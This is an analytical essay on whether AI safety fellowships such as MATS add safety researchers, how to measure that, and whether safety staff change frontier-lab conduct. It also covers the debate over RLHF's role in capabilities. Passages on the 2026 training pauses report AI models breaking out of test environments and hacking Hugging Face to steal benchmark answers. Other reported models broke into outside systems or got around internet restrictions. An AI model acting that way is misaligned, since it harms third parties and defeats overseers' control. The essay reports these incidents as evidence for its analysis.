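In case A the program adds 30 safety researchers and removes 15 capability researchers. If one safety researcher offsets ten capability researchers, the net gain is 30 + 15/10, or 31.5 safety researchers. In case B it adds 15 safety researchers and 8 capability researchers, for a net gain of 15 − 8/10, or 14.2.

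The same alumni record therefore fits two programs, one of which does more than twice as much good as the other. The exchange rate makes much less difference:

| Capability researchers offset by one safety researcher | Net gain, case A | Net gain, case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 7 |
| 5 | 33 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 31.5 | 14.2 |
| 100 | 30.2 | 14.9 |

In Case B, the program multiplies the number of people in capability work by five, an increase of eight. If a safety researcher does ten times as much good as a person in capability work does harm, those eight people together do less harm than one safety researcher does good. To cancel the program's whole gain, each of them would have to do almost twice as much harm as a safety researcher does good.

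So far the model has treated safety work at a lab as equal to safety work anywhere else. Rogero and Ellen would reject that, because they think safety work at labs helps them build stronger models or makes them look responsible. The program adds 20 lab safety jobs in both cases. If each job also does some harm not yet counted, the program breaks even when the harm per job equals the net gain divided by 20, which is 1.58 safety researchers in case A and 0.71 in case B.

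In case A, the program does net harm only if a lab safety job does considerably more harm than good. In case B, the program can do net harm even if a lab safety job does more good than harm. For example, if each lab job did 1 unit of good and 0.75 units of harm, the program would do slightly more harm than good overall, partly because it also moved five people to labs from safety jobs elsewhere.

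A critic who thinks lab safety jobs are harmful could therefore reject a program even if none of its alumni did capability work, while a supporter who thinks those jobs are valuable could accept a program where 10% or even 20% did. With numbers like these, they disagree mainly about the 20 people on lab safety teams, so a more accurate estimate of the share doing capability work would not settle the argument.

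The result depends on the program sending many more people to lab safety teams than would have gone there anyway. If it added only five such jobs and the other totals stayed the same, each would have to do four times as much harm before the program's harms equaled its benefits. The model also leaves out differences in ability, so it doesn't count the effect of making people better at jobs they would have had anyway.

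It also doesn't count time, which matters most to MATS's own account of its work. Suppose all 80 safety researchers would have entered the field without the program, but six months later. The program then adds 40 years of safety work in total. Case B's 15 additional researchers would take about two years and eight months to produce as much. Over 40-year careers they would produce 600 years of work, so bringing in people who would not otherwise have entered the field would be far more valuable than helping others enter sooner. But if AI takes over most research within two years, helping people enter sooner would be worth more.

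### How to find out

The best evidence would come from comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed. Programs turn away most applicants, and the last person admitted probably differs little from the first one rejected. If the two groups had similar prospects before the program and different careers afterward, the program is the likely cause. When admission depends on a score, researchers call this comparison a regression discontinuity design, because they look for a sudden jump in outcomes at the cutoff.

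*Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2025) used the method on all 35 public universities in Texas, comparing applicants with test scores just above and just below the cutoffs. Those who barely got in gained an extra year of education at four-year institutions. They were 12 percentage points more likely to earn a bachelor's degree, and they eventually earned 8% more.

AI safety programs have much of what such a study needs. Thomas-Walters audited 17 of them and found that every one scored applicants numerically, kept their contact details and rejected a large majority of them. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their results. The closest she found was a 2024 survey by Fodor and Tidmarsh, which compared people who attended effective altruism conferences with people who did not. It did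 not study a training program or use the admissions process to form its groups.

There is good reason to think that applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff are similar. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. The average rating barely changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. One of the two strongest performers was first rated "below average". At MATS, a coding test predicted who got in, but *MATS fellow selection* reports that it had no relation to how mentors later rated them. Some people therefore got in for reasons that had little to do with how well they would perform.

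Thomas-Walters would look up each person 18 months after the decision and record whether they worked full time on AI safety, with publications as a second measure. Much of this information is public, so the study would not depend on who answers a survey. A program would need fresh consent or a documented legal basis to use old applications. The researchers should publish their definitions before seeing the data, and whoever classifies the jobs should not know which applicants got in.

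Eighteen months is too short to catch many moves from safety teams to product teams, so it would be worth checking again after three and five years. The study should also record safety jobs at labs separately from safety jobs elsewhere. Otherwise, it could measure the capability share precisely without helping to resolve the main disagreement in the model.

The sample it needs depends on the size of the effect. The table shows how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The last column is for a full regression discontinuity design, which must separate the effect of admission from the tendency of higher scorers to do better anyway. That takes about four times as many people when scores are evenly spread.

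| True difference between the groups | Simple comparison, people per group | Regression discontinuity, people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% against 50% in safety work (case A) | about 36 | about 140 |
| 80% against 65% in safety work (case B) | about 135 | about 540 |
| 10% against 2% in capability work (case B) | about 135 | about 540 |
| 80% against 75% in safety work | about 1,090 | about 4,360 |

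For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list. Comparing the lower half of those offered places with the waiting list would give roughly 60 people per group. A simple comparison could detect the effect in case A with one cohort and the effect in case B with three, which is about a year's intake. The more demanding design would need nine cohorts for case B, so most programs would have to pool their data.

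Rejected applicants who get in later would increase the number of people the study needs. About 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers*. If a quarter of the comparison group later went through the program and gained the full benefit, the difference in case B would shrink from 15 points to about 11, and a simple comparison would need about 240 people in each group. Other rejected applicants would join a different fellowship. Comparing alumni with them would measure the benefit of MATS over the next best program, which is smaller than its benefit over no training.

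MATS also has no single cutoff for admission. Its one sharp cutoff is for entry to the last stage of the application process, and applicants who barely clear it almost never receive an offer. Because the streams make the admission decisions, a study would have to compare the last people each stream chose with the next ones on its list, then combine the results.

Even a large and careful study could overstate the benefit to the field. If fellows win jobs that the rejected applicants would otherwise have had, the gap between the two groups grows even though the number of safety researchers stays the same. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers who else reached the final round and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied.

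A commenter who had worked on ML4Good, which runs bootcamps, said the staff run each one mostly for the best three participants, who they expect to achieve more than the other 12 combined. A study that compares the last applicant admitted with the first one rejected would miss the program's effect on those three. Someone else asked whether such a study would therefore understate a program's effect, and Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to find a safety job without help. She gave no data for this, and the ML4Good commenter relied on personal experience. Such a study would be more useful for deciding whether to add ten places than whether a program should exist.

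Another commenter wanted MATS to choose one cohort by lottery from its best applicants. A lottery would avoid most of these difficulties. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows, that results would take 6 to 18 months, and that a weaker cohort could do lasting harm when there may be only a few years left to prepare for human-level AI. These objections are serious, but as Thomas-Walters pointed out, none of them applies to looking up people MATS has already accepted or rejected.

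Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times but never made the investigations public. Outsiders can't tell whether these included a comparison group. In the same discussion, ML4Good said it had just published an impact assessment and would try to include a comparison group for its next cohort. MATS could start sooner, because it has application data going back to its sixth cohort, in 2024, and enough time has passed to see where many of those applicants went.

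## Whether safety-trained staff change what frontier labs do

A training program can bring people into a frontier lab who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, yet the lab may still train and release the same models. The program changes the lab's conduct only if those people keep the priorities they arrived with, gain a say in decisions, and get the lab to do something it would not have done without them. Senior staff may go years without asking for their opinion, or may consult the safety team and then overrule it. A lab may also become more cautious because of an accident or a new law, regardless of who works there.

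### How a nonprofit's idea became company policy

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a company's promise that its safeguards will keep up with what its models can do. The company lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and tests new models for them. If a model has one of these abilities, the company must guard it more closely or limit its use before going further. Anthropic's original policy implied that the company would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind.

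ARC Evals, the testing team of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, developed the idea and later became METR. Beth Barnes, who led the team, and Paul Christiano, who founded the center, had both worked on alignment at OpenAI. The people behind the idea had therefore moved from a lab to a nonprofit before the idea reached labs.

Anthropic released the first version of its responsible scaling policy in September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. ARC Evals published its own general account later that month, so Anthropic can't have learned of the idea from that publication. It probably learned of it through outside advice from ARC Evals, which it also thanked for helping to design tests. The idea could have spread this way without anyone leaving ARC Evals for Anthropic.

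Still, Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety, and a company with different leaders might have ignored the proposal. Staff may have mattered even at this stage, although these were founders, not recent fellowship graduates.

OpenAI published a similar policy, its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Both companies already had a public example to copy, and the UK government had asked leading labs to set out their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. The example and the government pressure can explain why the companies adopted these policies, even if no staff had changed organizations. Still, safety researchers inside the two labs may have sped up adoption or made the policies stricter.

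In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while its rivals did not, less responsible companies could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would have forced it to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. Withholding that declaration could have given outsiders a misleading picture of the risk.

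Holden Karnofsky led the development of the new version of Anthropic's policy and used his influence to loosen it. He was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. He had co-founded Coefficient Giving and promoted this kind of policy from outside, including in the report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. His move is the clearest case of someone influencing the policy by changing jobs.

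Karnofsky came to think that specific commitments had been a mistake and that ambitious goals would work better, a change that didn't require him to stop worrying about AI. Someone can keep their priorities and gain enough influence to change what a lab does, yet still disappoint people who expected those priorities to lead to a particular policy. The people running a training program can select trainees who care about catastrophic risk, but they can't know what those trainees will think is the best way to reduce it after several years at a company.

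How much protection the change removed depends on whether Anthropic would have kept its promise. The old policy had always allowed the company to revise it, including if rivals made no similar commitments, but some employees had told critics to hold Anthropic to the promise. If the company would have abandoned the promise as soon as it became hard to keep, dropping it early removed little protection and was more honest. But the loss could be large if the promise would have made Anthropic's leaders stop even once.

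### People, papers and tests

Outside advice and published examples seem to have done the most to spread the idea of these policies. People with authority inside the companies had the most control over whether it lasted. ARC Evals could advise several competing labs as a small team. If its members had all joined Anthropic in 2023, they might have written a better policy there but would have found it harder to advise OpenAI.

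A published policy also gives outsiders a standard to apply. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the models might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it could build better controls. The experts could argue this without contacts inside the company, but they could not settle the question. OpenAI had not confirmed whether a model had reached the threshold.

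Such policies depend on tests, because a company can't enforce a limit on dangerous abilities it can't measure. Small organizations such as METR and Apollo Research can design good tests, but they depend on the labs to give them access and to respond to bad results. A former colleague on a lab's safety team might help with both. It is therefore hard to say whether people or tests influence labs more, since outside tests and worried employees may each have no effect without the other.

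Papers and tests can reach more labs than a hire can. A lab can use a paper without employing its author, and so can its rivals. But only an employee can object in a meeting when a manager proposes to release a model early. For a small organization with one good idea, publishing it and advising several labs is probably the better choice. Placing people in labs matters more for decisions that depend on confidential information or that a company makes in a few days.

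### Superalignment and the people who left

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known case of safety staff losing influence. OpenAI announced the team in 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years, according to NBC DFW. Its leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both said in May 2024 that they were leaving, and OpenAI disbanded the team ten months after announcing it.

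Leike wrote at the time that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise until then and supplied computing power at a steady rate, the team would have received only about a fifth of the four-year total. The promise did not protect the researchers once their leaders had gone.

Two of the most senior safety researchers in the industry could not prevent this team's closure, so a recent fellow would be unlikely to succeed in a similar situation. But Sutskever was one of the board members who voted to fire Sam Altman in 2023, and that conflict may have reduced support for the team. The closure is therefore weaker evidence about how labs treat safety teams whose leaders have not tried to remove the chief executive.

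Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern that appeared at other companies before OpenAI. Idealistic employees meet resistance, and some speak out. The company then dissolves their team in a reorganization and says the team's work is now everyone's responsibility. Platformer compares OpenAI in 2024 with Meta, where this process led to Frances Haugen's whistleblowing, and with Google's AI ethics team after Google fired Timnit Gebru.

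Losing a team or leaving a company doesn't necessarily change a person's priorities. In 2024 William Saunders, Daniel Ziegler and Neel Nanda signed an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks. In 2026 they signed another letter about the dangers of AI, when Saunders and Ziegler were working at Anthropic and Nanda at Google. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, signed the second letter too. So did Sutskever, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. These well-known people had already taken public positions, so they are a poor guide to how many less prominent employees gradually lose interest.

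Resignations are also evidence that people keep their priorities, and often that they think they can achieve more outside the labs. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the 2026 letter in July and quit in September, warning that AI could kill all humans. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, set up the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the nonprofit would press for outside audits of frontier models and develop standards for them.

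People who resign from a lab lose whatever say they had inside it, but they may still influence it from outside. Steven Adler left OpenAI after four years and called the race to build human-level AI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). He had led a team that tested models for dangerous abilities and for the ability to do AI research, according to MATS's *Steven Adler*. He later co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that helped organize the letter of July 2026.

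### The employee letter

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier AI companies warned that their employers might be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They pointed out that each company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

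akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list on the day the letter appeared, counted 1,134 signatories. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. More people signed over the next few days. Andrew Trask, whose figures appear in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, compared the signatures that evening with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

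| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | about 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | about 10,500 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | about 10,200 |

LinkedIn's headcount for OpenAI looks too high. If OpenAI's staff numbered between the 4,500 it had in March and the 8,000 it planned for December, the share who signed the letter would be between 4.4% and 7.8%. Anthropic's share would still be higher, but by less. Anthropic looks for concern about safety when it hires, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, which must have made signing easier for everyone below him. So its higher share is not good evidence that training programs made the difference.

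Fellowship alumni signed the letter, but the names at the top belong mostly to executives, chief scientists and senior researchers, including Amodei, four other Anthropic founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Many of them were established before today's fellowships existed. The signers also include Gabriel Wu, who went from Harvard's student group to OpenAI, and others such as Evan Hubinger and Fabien Roger, who had worked at safety nonprofits before joining Anthropic.

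Nobody seems to have published a count of the alumni who signed. Comparing the 867 names on the launch list with the programs' records would give a partial count, since the other 267 signatories were anonymous. To learn whether training made people more likely to sign, one would also need to know how many alumni at the same companies didn't sign.

Small organizations had a clearer role in organizing the letter. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Guidelight and another nonprofit, Encode AI, helped organize it. Adler and Joseph Kwon, a researcher at Guidelight, are both listed as mentors at MATS. Kwon earlier worked on AI governance with GovAI, according to MATS's *Joseph Kwon (Joe)*. People from the network that trains fellows therefore helped staff at rival companies act together, which may have mattered more than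 how many alumni each company employed.

Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026), although his name is not on the launch list. Anthropic supported the letter, and OpenAI agreed that the world might at some point need to pace the development of AI. Leaders who help draft a letter and then welcome it may have agreed with their staff all along, or may have seen a chance to keep the demands mild, but they are not giving in to a revolt.

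The signatories' demands were mild. They asked the government to prepare for a slowdown and asked nothing of their employers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. Their views varied widely. Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on the dangers of misaligned models, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned response seemed better than a panicked one.

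Some of the signatories' reasons came from tests of AI systems. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta and a professor at Berkeley, cited two cybersecurity benchmarks on which AI agents had found and exploited real software flaws. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years testing AI capabilities at Google, wrote that the recent pace of progress had still shocked him. Neither comment mentions a training program. Evidence of what models could do may have persuaded many employees who had no contact with a fellowship.

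The Hugging Face breach probably helped too, because OpenAI had disclosed it only a week before the letter came out. Organizing such a letter from scratch in a week would have been hard, so the effort had probably begun earlier. Anthropic had already warned about automated AI research in June. The breach better explains how many people signed the letter than why it existed.

The letter is good evidence that hundreds of lab employees care about the risks, and some evidence that companies listen when enough employees speak together. It doesn't show that any lab acted differently, because a company can endorse a request to the government without changing its own plans.

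### The training pauses

The labs changed their plans within weeks. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had put reinforcement learning on a two-week pause for models it meant to deploy. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

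These pauses are better evidence that labs sometimes act against their immediate commercial interest than any letter is. They also seem to conflict with the idea that no company can slow down alone, although a delay of a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the sustained slowdown the signatories had in mind.

Incidents explain the timing of the pauses well. OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during badly configured tests. Press reports differ on what led to OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that got around internet restrictions on September 20, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, the pause followed unauthorized actions by OpenAI's own systems.

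Even a company with no interest in the long-term risks would have had reasons to stop, because models that attack outsiders can lead to lawsuits, frighten customers and damage the company's own computers. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved, and restricted researchers' access to it. Any competent security team might have recommended the same steps, even without training in AI safety.

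Government pressure is another possible cause. Nolan reports that the Trump administration restricted several frontier models in the two months before the letter. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. The companies had good reason to fear stricter treatment if another model escaped. But these restrictions covered access to finished models, so a lab could have obeyed them while continuing to train new ones. Regulation therefore explains delayed releases better than it explains paused training.

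Safety staff may have affected how the companies responded, even if incidents determined when they did. The staff might have noticed the problem sooner, argued for a longer pause or set stricter conditions for starting again. Public evidence doesn't show whether they did, because neither company has published a full account of who proposed the pauses and what alternatives its leaders rejected.

Comparing the two companies doesn't help much either. If a larger share of worried staff led to longer pauses, Anthropic should have stopped more of its work than OpenAI, but it seems to have stopped less, at least by the end of September. OpenAI's incidents were more serious, though, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to staff and how much to the incidents.

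### What limits influence inside a lab

Confidentiality agreements make it hard for staff who lose an argument inside a company to continue it outside. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that the employees who signed the 2024 letter complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies. They asked the companies not to enforce agreements that banned criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent organizations. According to VentureBeat, they also wanted protection for anyone who disclosed confidential information about risks after other methods had failed.

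Six people signed that letter anonymously, four of whom were current OpenAI staff. In 2026 almost a quarter of the signatories on the launch list withheld their names, even though many of their bosses had signed. Some may have wanted to avoid attention online. Still, people who hesitate to put their names to a request their employer supports are likely to be more careful about criticizing that employer.

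Secrecy also distorts the evidence about influence. The public hears when a safety researcher resigns in protest, but rarely when one persuades a manager to delay a model by two weeks. Public cases may therefore make staff look less effective than they are. But it is equally possible that many employees lose arguments and stay quiet, which outsiders wouldn't hear about either.

Company shares can make these agreements more effective. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Even without such a threat, someone who leaves early gives up shares they would have earned by staying. The prospect of losing shares doesn't keep everyone quiet, though. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, according to NDTV (September 2026).

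The type of job also matters. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. They said frontier labs divide the work between researchers, who test new safety methods, and engineers, who build those methods into products. An engineer who makes a model refuse more harmful requests, for example, must avoid making it worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. According to the interviews, people can't study this engineering work outside a frontier lab, and it requires senior software engineering skills that usually take years in industry to learn.

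Labs mostly fill these jobs from within, with engineers who already know their systems. Outside fellows have a better chance of getting a research job, especially if they know how to test language models or are strongly committed to the lab's mission. A former fellow who invents a useful safety method may therefore depend on a colleague from a product team to get it into the model. The method may never reach users if that colleague thinks it makes the model too slow or too cautious.

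The interviews give a general impression of the field but no figures for how often this happens. One exception is Amanda Askell, who was a doctoral student in philosophy when she attended an effective altruism conference in 2015 and is now responsible for the personality of Anthropic's model Claude. Her views directly affect the product, but she reached that position over many years, not through a three-month fellowship.

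Some people MATS interviewed wanted programs to let fellows practice on large codebases like those at the labs, where they would have to coordinate changes with other engineers. This practice could make former fellows better candidates for jobs that turn research into products, but they would still compete with internal applicants who know the company's systems and have colleagues to vouch for them.

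## What safety researchers have contributed to AI capabilities

Some safety researchers have easily gotten their methods into products. People who joined AI labs to make AI safer developed much of the training that turned language models into chatbots. Many of them held jobs that an alumni survey would count as safety work.

The fullest account of this history is Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026). Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, working first on technical safety and later on governance. He argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI over the past decade that the distinction between alignment and capability research is now mostly meaningless. He also thinks that people in the field came to accept almost any argument that building AI, or joining a company that builds it, would eventually do good, and that they rarely criticized powerful people who misused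 such arguments.

Ngo argues that nobody should trust people with great power if they tend to bring about the opposite of what they say they want, though he doesn't claim to know whether speeding up AI was bad for the world. He includes himself among those at fault, since he once downvoted a post about the field's silence on AI companies, probably for fear of alienating OpenAI.

Much of his evidence comes from memory and private conversations, and he deliberately doesn't take his former colleagues' stated motives at face value. His account is therefore more reliable on who worked on what than on why.

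### Human feedback and the road to ChatGPT

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs and choose the ones they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict how much people will like an output. They then adjust the original model so that its outputs get higher scores from the second.

Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Jan Leike and several co-authors published an influential version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017. They wanted to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down as a formula. The systems learned Atari games and simulated robot movements from human judgments of less than 1% of their behavior. Christiano had just finished a doctorate in learning theory, and he later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to an interview by Filan (2021). He saw RLHF as a first step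 toward supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check.

OpenAI's researchers moved from games to language models, and in early 2022 the company announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that was much better at following instructions. OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model over 100 times its size. According to Ngo, someone who only wanted more capable AI would have done very little differently in this series of papers.

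Another project led more directly to ChatGPT. In 2021 John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist at OpenAI with some sympathy for safety, was working on WebGPT, which let GPT models browse the internet. He argued that models would be more honest if they could look things up. This argument apparently helped persuade several researchers who cared about alignment to join him, including William Saunders, who later signed both open letters by lab employees. A researcher who was on the team around that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT therefore kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training but dropped web browsing, the feature Schulman had argued would make models more honest.

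That argument was open to doubt even at the time. A commenter on Ngo's essay who was then at OpenAI remembered telling everyone involved that it was obviously a poor reason to expect the project to help with safety.

RLHF was of limited use on weak models, so some safety researchers wanted stronger ones. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model good enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values. He then led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 of the most powerful chips available, when a model trained on a few dozen was considered large. Ngo believes that Christiano opposed the strategy of building larger models, while Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher at OpenAI, supported it.

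OpenAI might well have built GPT-3 without Amodei. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wanted to test how far larger models could go, and Sam Altman wanted to take the biggest risk possible. But some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, so a different research leader might have taken longer.

### The dispute over RLHF

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He thought RLHF research on real alignment problems was good, but didn't think all RLHF research was. He expected safety research to cause only a small part of the progress in capabilities, because few people did it and they weren't trying to speed up AI. He also thought that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more useful.

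Oliver Habryka found this hard to believe so soon after the success of ChatGPT. In a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and he credited most of ChatGPT's success to it. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value.

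Christiano replied that ChatGPT had such an effect because the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were, and that someone would have made them notice sooner or later. He was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, an increase of 2% to 5%. He guessed that this might bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks.

Both estimates depend on how much investment ChatGPT caused, but the effect of RLHF depends more on how much later a similar product would have appeared without it. If another method or another company would have produced an equally popular chatbot six months later, RLHF brought the boom forward by about six months, whether the boom was worth $10 billion or $1 trillion. If imitation would have worked just as well at the time, RLHF made almost no difference to when the boom began.

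Ngo argues from the InstructGPT result that imitation would not have worked as well as RLHF. He says the large model in OpenAI's comparison had already learned from examples of good answers, so RLHF must have added a great deal. But in the passage Ngo quotes from the announcement, OpenAI calls that model only "GPT‑3", and Ngo added the detail about its training himself. If the model was ordinary GPT-3, the comparison shows that some kind of extra training helped enormously, but not that RLHF was better than imitation. Beth Barnes of METR gave Ngo another reason to be cautious about the result, which is that the small model had probably learned to please the particular people who judged it.

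Ngo also cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which he says had no RLHF and gave fairly unhinged answers. This is evidence that RLHF made chatbots more pleasant to use. But if he is right about how Microsoft trained Sydney, it is also evidence that a large company would release a chatbot without RLHF.

Another comment on Christiano's post argued that Schulman's team would have developed RLHF, or something equally good, without the earlier safety work. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 did well. The argument seems plausible and makes a delay of several years unlikely, though a delay of some months is harder to rule out.

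Christiano's other defense was that holding back can create what he and others call an overhang. If researchers wait while computer chips get cheaper and more plentiful, someone may later use all of those chips at once, and AI may improve too fast for anyone to respond. On this argument, early progress leaves less room for a sudden jump. Christiano wrote that avoiding RLHF would at best slow progress for a while and lead to "faster and more abrupt change later".

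Ngo replies that people used this argument to justify speeding up whichever part of AI they worked on, while assuming that some other part would hold progress back. Altman used it too, then planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have increased the supply of chips, the supposed danger. A commenter answers that Ngo misunderstood the argument, which is that progress will be slower once AI reaches a dangerous level, not that AI will reach that level later. The correction is fair, but the argument still works only if early progress doesn't attract much more investment in chips. After ChatGPT, investment in chips and data centers grew enormously.

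A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, had praised a follow-up paper on RLHF, mainly for measuring how the method fails when pushed too far. Ngo said this moved him a little toward thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time.

### DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind paid little attention to the first GPT models. The leaders there who thought seriously about human-level AI mostly expected it to come from systems that learned by acting in virtual worlds. Irving, who joined DeepMind from OpenAI in 2019, argued that learning from text was enough, because the people who wrote it already understood the world.

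In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving later led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which his team presented as a way to improve alignment. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, but he later said that a real chatbot needed it. According to Ngo, Sparrow was important for the development of Google's Gemini.

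DeepMind would probably have built a large language model soon anyway. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, which helped persuade DeepMind to put more resources into language models. Irving may therefore have saved the company months rather than years. He has since left for UK AISI. He wrote that he thought the arguments for safety work at labs were correct in many cases but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

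Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), described an attempt to train an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers wrote that earlier alignment work had been narrow or speculative because nobody had a capable, general AI system to study. Ngo objects that they were building an assistant so that they could then make it safe, rather than making an existing one safer. The assistant they built became the predecessor of Claude.

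The paper probably did little to speed up the arrival of chatbots, since OpenAI announced InstructGPT within about two months. Anthropic also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and OpenAI released ChatGPT first. Ngo credits Anthropic for holding Claude back. That decision is the clearest case here of a lab giving up a commercial advantage because of safety concerns.

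Anthropic may have had more effect as a competitor than through any paper. One critic guessed that the company had sped up AI by three to five months, mostly because OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner than it would have without a new rival. Someone else replied that releasing a product a few months early doesn't bring every later advance forward by the same amount.

### Would someone else have done it?

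Researchers at each lab could say that if they didn't build a chatbot, someone else would. Ngo's best argument is that many of the people who would have built one instead were also worried about AI. Safety-minded researchers helped build the early chatbots at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Each may have been right that refusing alone would change little, but if all of them had refused, the delay could have been much longer.

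Safety researchers weren't the only people able to start the chatbot boom. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT, and in 2021 it announced its own conversational model, LaMDA. But its leaders apparently lacked urgency, since they declined to combine their separate language projects until ChatGPT alarmed them. Without the safety researchers, the boom would probably have come later, though not many years later.

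Other researchers did hold back. Janus, a pseudonymous independent researcher, knew about chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became common. This technique improves a model's answers by having it write out its reasoning first. Ngo understands that Janus didn't publicize it widely for fear of speeding up AI. A commenter who had urged EleutherAI, a group of open-source AI researchers, to keep quiet about the same technique was no longer sure this had made any difference, because others found it anyway.

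Withholding ideas for improving AI can also hurt a small organization, because it gets little credit for work it doesn't publish. Jan Kulveit wrote that his Prague research group, ACS, spent part of a retreat in early 2023 discussing obvious ways to make language models better at long tasks. The group decided not to publish them and returned to theory. He thought pursuing the ideas might have made its members richer and more famous. Instead, ACS had trouble keeping people and raising money until 2026.

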